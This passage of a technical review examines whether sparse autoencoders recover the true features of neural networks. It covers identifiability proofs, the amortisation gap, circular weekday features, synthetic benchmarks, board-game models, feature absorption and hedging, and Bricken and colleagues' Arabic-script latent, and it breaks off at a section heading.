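Dictionary learning must also find Φ, which requires varied data. If each activation combines two features, it lies in the plane spanned by their directions. A feature that occurs with several partners lies in several of these planes, and its direction is the line where they meet. If two features always occur together, the data may show only the plane they share. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that activations can determine the features even if there are more features than dimensions and their number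 is unknown. The proof requires that each activation contain only a few features and that the feature directions be nearly perpendicular. The features determined this way are the smallest set that accounts for the activations.

Checking the restricted isometry property on a real dictionary is infeasible, since 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time allow about 10^96 combinations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires the property only for combinations that actually occur. It proves that if two autoencoders meet this weaker condition, reconstruct well and see varied enough data, they must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

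Two sparse autoencoders can agree on the dictionary and still encode the same activation differently. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the activation (1.4, 1.4) is both 1.4 times the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two. Both codes use two directions and reconstruct the activation exactly, so the training objective of a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 doesn't favor either one.

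### Whether networks store features as sparse sums

All of this starts from y = Φz. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, try to derive that form from the way networks learn. They suppose that the world has underlying variables z, such as whether a scene contains an elephant. Some unknown process g turns z into an image, and the network f turns the image into an activation. Their argument then has three steps:

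1. A theorem by Reizinger and colleagues from 2024 shows that if a network and the linear classifier on top of it reach the lowest possible classification loss, f(g(z)) is a linear function of z, even though f and g are not linear themselves. The activation is then Φz.
2. If z is sparse enough, compressed sensing can recover it, up to the order and scale of its entries.
3. Since nobody can compare the result with the true z, a measure of interpretability has to stand in. This assumes that a true feature is easier to understand than any mixture of features.

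In one example, adding a vision model's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball gives a result close to its activation for a picture of both.

The steps of this argument are not fully compatible, because the theorem requires as many variables as dimensions, while compressed sensing is needed only when there are more variables than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that this requirement excludes superposition. The theorem also assumes that the variables are spread over a sphere rather than sparse, and that training finds the global optimum. It describes the activations that feed the final classifier, while most autoencoders are applied to a middle layer.

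Klindt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in dimensions and raise a further problem. "A blue triangle and a red square" has the same parts as "a blue square and a red triangle", so a network that distinguishes them must store something besides the sum of the four parts. The derivation makes sparse sums more plausible but doesn't prove that language models use them.

### The amortisation gap

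Amortised inference means applying one learned encoding function to every input instead of solving for each input's code separately. The amortisation gap is how far the resulting codes fall short of the best ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU always has a gap, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a solver would succeed.

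If the encoder is correct whenever a feature occurs alone, latent 1 gets the correct score from feature 1 and a score of zero or less from feature 2. When both features are present, the scores add, so latent 1 is correct only if feature 2 contributes exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so an encoder that is also correct on pairs would have to map N features to N latents without interference, which no matrix can do from an activation with fewer than N dimensions.

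The same obstacle appeared in the example of three directions in a plane. It also explains why compressed sensing needs about K ln(N/K) dimensions, while in the result of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng the number grows roughly with K². They require each feature to be read out linearly, whereas compressed sensing allows a solver.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older proofs that a one-pass encoder approximately recovers most randomly drawn codes if training starts near the right dictionary. The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that inadequate training can widen it.

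O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2, one with a standard encoder, one with an encoder that had an extra hidden layer, and one with an iterative solver. They had a language model describe 500 latents from each and tested the descriptions on new examples. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with the hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two.

The GPT-2 result shows that a stronger encoder need not give latents that are harder to describe. The network might still be unable to use those latents, so the result does not settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a method could be "too strong". The solver should have had the smallest gap, but it gained nothing. The researchers say they had not optimised it for this scale.

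Nelson and colleagues gave the encoder five rounds of refinement, which nearly closed the gap on artificial data. On Pythia-160M, the refinement cut the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between the latents active in two training runs fell from 53% to 38%. They attribute this drop to the optimisation. Another possible explanation is that real activations are only partly sparse sums, and a more powerful encoder fits the rest differently in each run.

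### When the activation does not contain the feature

A solver can recover only the information an activation contains. In the earlier one-neuron model from Bricken and colleagues, the loss is lower when the neuron fires for two of the four equally common features than when it fires for one, so training produces a neuron whose firing doesn't identify which of the two is present. The loss equals the initial uncertainty about the feature, ln 4, minus the information in the neuron's state, and an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time.

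A neuron that fires for either A or B does not record which one was present, so no dictionary could separate the two. A latent for "A or B" would describe this network correctly.

The example depends on the features being about equally common. If A makes up 70% of the inputs and the others 10% each, a neuron that fires for A alone has a loss of 0.33 and one that fires for A and B has a loss of 0.44, so the monosemantic neuron is better.

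It also depends on there being only one neuron. If a second neuron fires for A and C, the four features produce the patterns (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both neurons are polysemantic, but together they identify every feature. A dictionary with one direction for each of the three non-zero patterns would separate the features.

Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by forcing a model's activations to be sparse. Even when they trained models with only one neuron active at a time, the neurons were not cleanly interpretable. They used the example to explain this failure, arguing that the usual training loss for language models rewards this kind of merging. An autoencoder minimises squared error, which does not necessarily reward it.

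### Features with several dimensions

Compressed sensing treats each feature as one direction with one strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* proposes a test for features that do not fit this description. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made of latitude and longitude would split if the two are independent, and a feature for dog breeds would split because the breeds exclude one another.

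The days of the week nearly pass the test. Researchers grouped an autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the seven days in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers then moved an activation to another day's place on a circle while the model answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation did.

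A point on a circle needs two coordinates, so sparsity favours many latents that each cover a short arc. With 36 evenly spaced directions, every point is within 5 degrees of one of them, and a single active latent can reconstruct it with an error of at most 0.8% of its squared length. No latent in this dictionary represents the circle as a whole.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this tiling. It uses the term capture for the alternative, in which a small fixed group of latents spans the whole curved set. The paper proves that an idealised solver achieves capture if the reconstruction error is low, a group of k directions spans the k dimensions that the set occupies, and μ is below 1/(2k − 1). Real autoencoders combined tiling and capture, and spread each set over many partly redundant latents.

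Bhalla and colleagues use this to defend autoencoders against several negative results. Many tilings describe a circle equally well, so different training runs can learn different latents. Steering with a single latent works badly because it moves the activation off the circle. If they are right, these failures are little evidence about whether the dictionary preserves the information. But their defence also implies that a single latent is the wrong unit for such concepts. They look instead for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude each other.

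But the weekday circle may not be a continuous set. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. However, explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

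They also pushed activations halfway to the next day, which changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push off the circle, along the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states, which an ordinary dictionary could represent with seven latents. Weekdays are a favourable case for this conclusion because there are only seven, and the result could be different for colour or temperature. A circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, so its shape alone is not enough to identify the units.

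A network may represent values on a circle without using the circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle, where half a turn would give the answer. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying in the other direction often produced "14".

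This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. The circle represents the day or month named in the question. The addition happens later, at the last token, where Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle until several layers after the sum had appeared.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, object more generally that decomposing activations in isolation finds structure in the activations, and that this structure may differ from the variables the network computes with.

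Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can represent a red square with one latent for "red" and another for "square", or with a single latent for "red square". If the directions for "red" and "square" are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the pair and √2 for the single latent, while L0 is 2 for the pair and 1 for the single latent. Both measures are therefore lower for the single latent, even though the network never uses that combination of colour and shape.

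Sparsity can also favour separate features over combined ones. If an activation contained every pairing of three colours and three shapes, nine combined latents would have to fire, but only six separate ones. An Apollo researcher gives a counterexample of this kind but still considers the objection sound, because the network may use the less sparse description.

The main reply is to check how latents affect the network's output, which the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure. This check works well in another of Apollo's examples, where ten neurons together compute x² and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. Nine of the ten perpendicular directions in that space therefore have no effect on the output, and ablating a latent that lay along one of them would show this.

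*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues for the same check even when researchers know the true directions. Researchers usually count a direction as recovered if some latent has a large absolute cosine similarity with it. But small networks often store two features in opposite directions, so a latent for one feature also counts as recovering the other. That latent is inactive when the other feature is present, so ablating it then has no effect.

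The check is much weaker for the red square, because ablating the "red square" latent changes answers about red squares, as its description predicts, whether or not the network has a "red square" variable. One would also have to test whether the latents for "red square" and "red circle" affect answers about colour in the same way.

Some researchers don't mind if latents represent combinations of features. They see interpretation as translation into human terms and think connections to later layers would show which latents belong together. The Apollo researchers reply that the same argument applies to raw neurons, which also contain every feature in some combination. They want methods to use information about the network's computation from the start, such as its gradients, its weights or several layers at once. Transcoders and crosscoders do this to some extent, but the Apollo researchers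 expect the basic versions to have similar problems.

### Computation without discrete features

Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that a complete catalogue of features would describe everything a network does. Smith accepts that many concepts correspond to directions. But a network could also have variables like the counter in a program's loop, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Nobody could interpret such a variable just by reading the texts that activate it.

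Llama's intermediate sum is roughly this kind of variable. For "six months after August", the sum is 14, which appears in neither that phrase nor the answer, "February". Feucht and colleagues found the sum by guessing that it might exist and testing the guess with interventions. Such variables can therefore be found, but someone who had only a latent's strongest examples might have missed this one.

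Some knowledge may not correspond to any variable. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. It may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured that move, in which case the reason for the choice exists only in the search as a whole. The comparison with language models is loose, because AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code around its network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A simpler possibility is that many small rules together produce a tendency that none of them represents.

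This matters most for proposals to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, because a complete list could still omit a dangerous tendency that has no feature of its own. It matters much less for a search for particular worrying features, which can succeed wherever the network represents them.

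## Experiments in which the true features are known

An autoencoder may fail to find the true features even when the activations provably determine them. Researchers test whether it finds them by generating artificial activations from known features, or by studying networks on tasks whose relevant variables are easy to list.

### Good reconstructions without the right directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of these directions, chosen at random and each given a strength of around 1. They trained four autoencoder designs, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. These settings gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and sparsity, which are unknown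 for a real network. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. The last three still each explained roughly 67% of the variance.

This is a hard problem by the standards of compressed sensing. The number of dimensions needed is some constant times K ln(N/K). Here K ln(N/K) is 20 × ln(160), or about 101, and the space has only 100 dimensions. TopK's success shows that the data do determine the directions, so the other designs failed to find directions that could be recovered.

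Some features in real text are more common than others, so in a second version of the experiment the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million inputs to six in a hundred. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most of the features and still cover most of their occurrences. Representing a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs reduces the average squared error very little, so training only weakly favours giving it a latent. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use a dictionary to find rare but dangerous behaviour.

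Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's large lead to its hard limit, which makes it describe every activation with exactly 20 latents. The other designs control sparsity more loosely, so training can more easily find some other solution that reconstructs well. They did not test this explanation. The data also suit TopK, because the number of features present on each input is usually within about five of 20. In the experiment with 128 features that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK lost most of its recovery when k was too high. Korznikov and colleagues call the lead an artefact of their simple set-up, because TopK had no such advantage on a real language model when they compared it with partly random baselines.

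Their features also occur independently of each other, unlike features in language. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, but this is doubtful because their features overlap a lot. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it. *SynthSAEBench* gives a figure of about 0.15 for a billion random directions in a space the size of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream.

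### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* is a public set of artificial data that adds correlations and hierarchies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with overlaps close to that estimate of 0.15. A program generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with some correlation between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the features frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%.
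2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. Each parent has four children, for three generations. A child can be on only if its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be on at a time, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.
3. It gives each active feature a strength. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds them up and adds a constant offset.

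On average, 34 features are active at once. The standard test gives the autoencoder only 4,096 latents because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total cosine is as high as possible, then averages the cosines, ignoring their signs. The F1 score measures how well each latent's firing detects the feature closest to its direction. The scores can disagree because a latent can point in exactly the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs.

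Matryoshka dictionaries had the best MCC and F1 of the five designs tested, despite reconstructing poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal, as they are on language models. No design came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these features. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since each probe had a cut-off tuned to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counted as firing at any value above zero. Raising L0 made latents detect more true cases but also produced more false alarms, so tuning L0 did not close the gap.

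Matching pursuit, the step-by-step solver, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, every other design reconstructed less well, but matching pursuit reconstructed better while its MCC and F1 fell. It seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. Here a strong solver causes trouble because it can fit the activations well with the wrong dictionary, which is a different problem from the one Bricken and colleagues had in mind when they worried that a solver could be "too strong".

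The ranking of designs is less secure than these results suggest. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same artificial data and found that TopK recovered the true features best and Matryoshka worst. With k = 20, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. *SynthSAEBench* did not include plain TopK, so the papers conflict only over Matryoshka. They used different recovery scores and partly different values of L0, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

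*SynthSAEBench* concludes that the imperfect recovery can't be due to a failure of the linear representation hypothesis, since every feature in these data is a direction, and that a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. The first claim is right, but the second assumes that the artificial data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. According to the paper's own appendix, nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. Several patterns from language models reappear in the data, which is encouraging, but different causes could produce the same patterns.

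### Networks that play chess and Othello

A network trained on a board game learns its own features, and people can list every fact about the board. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small transformers, each with 8 layers and 512 dimensions. One had learned to predict the next move in 16 million human chess games, and the other in 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Both networks received only lists of moves, not board positions. To predict legal moves, which the chess model does 99.8% of the time, a network has to track where the pieces are.

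Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the board from the activations. The researchers therefore took each possible fact about a square as a candidate feature, such as "there is a knight on f3". This gives 64 × 12 = 768 facts for chess and 64 × 2 = 128 for Othello. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways:

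- Coverage takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages these latents' F1 scores. It is 1 if every fact has a latent of its own.
- Board reconstruction first finds latents that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time they fire. On new games, it then predicts that fact whenever one of these latents fires, and computes an F1 score for the whole board.

The best results were:

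| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders clearly found structure that the networks had learned, since they did far worse on a network with random weights. Coverage and reconstruction differ because a dictionary can represent most of the board without having a latent for each square. For example, a latent might fire only when a knight is on f3 and certain other pieces are in place. It would be right about the knight whenever it fired, but would miss most knights on f3. Several such latents can together capture what is on the square, which helps someone who wants the information but not someone who wants one latent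 per fact.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude from the comparison with probes that autoencoders don't capture everything in the activations. They acknowledge that another rule for reading the board could give different results. Under their rule, they ignore any latent that is right less than 95% of the time, so some of the missing information may still be in the dictionary.

Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on the new metrics, coverage and reconstruction, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered.

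Facts about squares may not be the networks' own features, since a probe's success shows only that they can be read from the activations. The latents mostly represented the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, with "my king" in place of "the white king", so the researchers used only positions where White was about to move. Some latents represented things that were not on the list of facts about squares, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. A low coverage score can therefore result from a poor list as well as from a poor dictionary.

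Like language models, these networks learned by predicting the next token, so their features come from training rather than from a researcher's program. In that respect, they resemble language models more closely than artificial data does. But unlike a chess position, the subject matter of ordinary text has no short and complete description.

### A supervised dictionary for one language task

Some narrow tasks in a real language model come close to having such a description. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and later heads use this information to avoid that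 name and copy the other.

Three attributes describe such a sentence: the indirect object's name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these labels, with one vector for each value of each attribute. For the example, the activation should be roughly

average activation + v(indirect object = Mary) + v(repeated name = John) + v(Mary comes first).

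*SAGE* (2024) describes how to fit the vectors by ordinary least squares. The method subtracts the average activation, records which attribute values apply to each sentence, and finds the vectors whose sums come closest to the activations.

Labels alone don't make these vectors the true features, so the researchers tested the supervised dictionary before using it as a benchmark:

- They replaced activations with their reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstruction and kept only the average and the leftover error, to see whether the model then failed.
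- They tried to change one attribute, such as the indirect object's name, by swapping a few dictionary elements. The target was the effect of inserting the activation from a sentence that really had the other name.
- They checked whether the elements had meanings in terms of the attributes and whether their effects matched those meanings.

The supervised dictionary did well on all of these tests. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder were then given the same tests, one trained on activations from the task's sentences and the other on activations from general web text. Both had latents that people could interpret but were worse than the supervised dictionary for controlling the model. Controlling it with the autoencoders trained on web text required changing more latents than with those trained on the task's sentences.

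The editing test ignores what latents mean, because it would be unfair to require an autoencoder to divide a sentence into the same three attributes as the researchers. For each sentence, a search can choose any latents to remove and add, and the score depends on how few it needs and how large the change is. The autoencoders' weaker control is therefore hard to explain as the result of finding a different but equally good set of variables.

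Makelov and colleagues describe two faults in the autoencoders trained on the task. In feature occlusion, an activation contains two attributes, one with a slightly larger magnitude, and the autoencoder tends to learn only that one, even if the model uses both. In over-splitting, an attribute with only two values, such as which name comes first, is divided among many latents with no clear meaning. Both faults also appeared in small artificial examples, so they may be general. GPT-2 Small is a real language model, though a small and old one. However, the sentences all follow a template, and little of what a model does with ordinary text depends on just three known attributes.

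### First letters and feature absorption

Spelling provides exact labels for thousands of tokens in a more modern model. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used these labels to find out why latents with apparently clear meanings fail to fire when they should. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan" beginning with T, and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at that word. They then looked for matching latents in the dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders.

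For every letter, one or a few latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest. None of the dictionaries detected first letters as well as the probes did. With a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while a high L0 led to fewer misses but more firing on words that didn't start with the letter.

In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead.

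The researchers measured each latent's effect on the score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. On "short", ablating latent 1085 reduced this difference far more than ablating any other latent. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When the researchers removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent had almost no effect. The latent for "short" had taken over the role of representing that the word starts with S. The researchers coined the term "feature absorption" for this.

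**Why sparsity rewards it.** Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short". The two directions have unit length and are perpendicular. The activation is s for 20% of inputs, which are other words with S, and s + h for the 5% that are "short". The direction h never occurs without s. Consider two latents whose weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

- The "S" latent has the encoder row s − δh and the decoder direction s.
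- The "short" latent has the encoder row h and the decoder direction h + δs.

On s, the latents have the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is s. On s + h, they have the values 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (h + δs) = s + h.

Both reconstructions are perfect for every δ, so the squared error cannot distinguish between them. The average L1 penalty, leaving out λ, is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ).

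It falls from 0.30 at δ = 0, where there is no absorption, to 0.25 at δ = 1, where the "S" latent does not activate on "short" at all, so training favours absorption.

In this proof from Chanin and colleagues, the second decoder direction grows longer as δ rises. If every direction must have unit length, the "short" latent must equal √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The penalty on "short" becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Counting active latents gives the same preference, as in the earlier "Lily" example.

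Trained autoencoders behaved as the calculation predicts. With four artificial features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered every feature perfectly when the features occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction. The second feature's latent kept exactly the right decoder direction, and only its encoder changed. That latent would get a perfect score on a metric that compares directions, such as MCC.

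The effect did not require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%, the general feature's latent still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired weakly or not at all when both were present.

To count cases in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly although none of the letter's main latents fired. A case counted as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect under ablation and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread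 across several latents or where the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has copied the letter to a later position.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, which can be harmless. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a small l. A person who finds both knows what each one covers and can combine them. With absorption, a latent fails to fire in cases that look arbitrary, and someone who reads only examples where it fires will not see them. Such gaps would be a serious problem in a latent meant to detect deception.

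The experiment used a real language model and features whose correct answers are known, so it is the closest of these settings to ordinary use. But first letters may be an extreme case. A given word always has the same first letter, so the hierarchy is perfect, and each letter has thousands of words that could absorb it. Concepts less closely tied to particular words may suffer more from partial absorption.

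### Feature hedging

A smaller dictionary, with no latents to spare for individual words, might avoid absorption, but it causes another problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that if a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent becomes a mixture of both. The squared error causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty.

Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the specific one on 10%. The encoder and decoder share one direction of unit length. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it reconstructs the 30% perfectly but misses the specific feature on the 10%, with an error of 1 each time, so the average error is 0.10. If it instead mixes the two features by tilting about 17 degrees towards the specific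 one, the error on the 30% rises to 0.08, but the error on the 10% falls to 0.45, which lowers the average to 0.07.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the specific feature never occurs alone and including it does not make the latent fire more often. If the features are merely correlated, a strong enough penalty can keep the latent pure. If they tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty again does not help. Only independent features left the latent pure at every penalty the researchers tried, and even then the decoder's bias picked up part of the missing feature.

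They looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing to train it alongside a copy without the added latents. If the old latents had been hedging, the new ones should take over the features mixed into them, so the old decoder directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. They did at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the wider dictionaries. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows which features the old latents should have represented, and adding latents could change a dictionary for other reasons.

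Widening a dictionary thus tends to reduce hedging but increase absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries also face this trade-off. Their first small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, so it acts as a very narrow dictionary and hedges more. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each group counts in the loss, but some hedging and absorption remained.

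## Detailed studies of features found in language models

Researchers who train autoencoders on language models that process ordinary text have to justify their interpretation of each latent individually. They examine what activates the latent, how it affects the model's output, and whether a similar one appears in another model. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. They examined models far weaker than current ones, and most used plain ReLU autoencoders, which newer designs have largely replaced. Researchers still use their methods, and much of the later dispute about autoencoders concerns results like theirs.

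In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the most thorough of these studies. They chose a model with one attention block followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they considered roughly the simplest language model that nobody understood. Such a small model writes badly, but a latent's effect on its output is almost linear, so they could calculate the effect from the weights. The dictionary they studied most closely has 4,096 latents.

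### A latent for Arabic script

Latent 3450 in this dictionary fires on text in Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share. The script has its own blocks of character codes, so a program can label millions of tokens by whether they are in Arabic script.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its value is above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times Arabic's share of the training tokens.

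Latent 3450 also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Many Arabic characters are split into two tokens, in which case latent 3450 fires only on the second and a different latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and the Arabic label was 0.74.

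Bricken and colleagues checked whether the network uses the latent by multiplying the latent's direction by the network's output weights, which shows how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The effect was close to zero for most tokens but much higher for a small, separate group of Arabic characters and their fragments. Ablating the latent on real text made the Arabic tokens that came next less likely, and the only tokens it made more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model wrote text that fitted the latent's description instead of continuing the sequence.

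No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, so someone checking neurons one at a time would have missed the latent.

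The researchers trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained a dictionary on its activations. One latent in that dictionary fires on nearly the same tokens as latent 3450, with a correlation of 0.91.

Latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 did well on the same tests, and their correlations with their counterparts in the second model were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85. The automatic labels were less reliable for these latents. The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with its label, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mostly to the label. Their rule for recognising base64 also accepted hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate latent in the dictionary.

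### From hand-picked latents to typical ones

The four latents show that dictionary learning can find specific directions that a network uses and that its neurons would not have revealed, but not how common such latents are. Bricken and colleagues chose these four because a simple rule could recognise the contexts in which they activate, and they describe the choice as cherry-picked. Alphabets and codes are also easier to define clearly than sarcasm or deception, so the method might work unusually well on them.

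To study ordinary latents, the researchers sampled them at random. A blinded rater gave the median latent 12 points out of 14 and the median neuron 0, which means that the rater could not even form a hypothesis about the neuron. The difference is large, but it rests on one person's judgement.

Claude, a language model, also did a version of the same job. It read texts on which a latent fired and wrote a description of the latent. A model then used the description to judge whether the latent would make a given token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were those the latent promotes most and half were random. Average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good test because the description is based on what activates the latent, while the question is about the latent's effects. Even at 74%, many latents have descriptions that predict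 their effects poorly, or effects that are hard to put into words.

Both comparisons leave out 460 of the 4,096 latents, so "typical" here means typical of the other 89%. Of the 460, 168 never fired across 100 million tokens, and 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and were unusual in other ways.

For the layer as a whole, the loss recovered was 79%, rising to 94.5% with the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents. These figures don't measure how much of the layer people understand, because the reconstructions also use latents that people can't interpret.

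The rater found that weak activations fitted a latent's description less well than strong ones, as with latent 3450. One possible cause is that the latent lies at a slight angle to the true feature. If its encoder picks up a tenth of an unrelated feature, and that feature has a strength of 8, the latent gets a value of 0.8 even when the true feature is absent, unless its threshold is high enough to block this. A latent's remaining polysemanticity may also lie in its weak activations.

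Bricken and colleagues argue that the strong activations matter most because they affect the output more. In a one-layer model this follows from the near-linear path to the output, and most of latent 3450's total activation comes from Arabic text. In deeper models the argument is only a rule of thumb. It also doesn't help someone who wants to use a latent as a detector, because a threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms will also exclude some real cases.

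### Feature splitting

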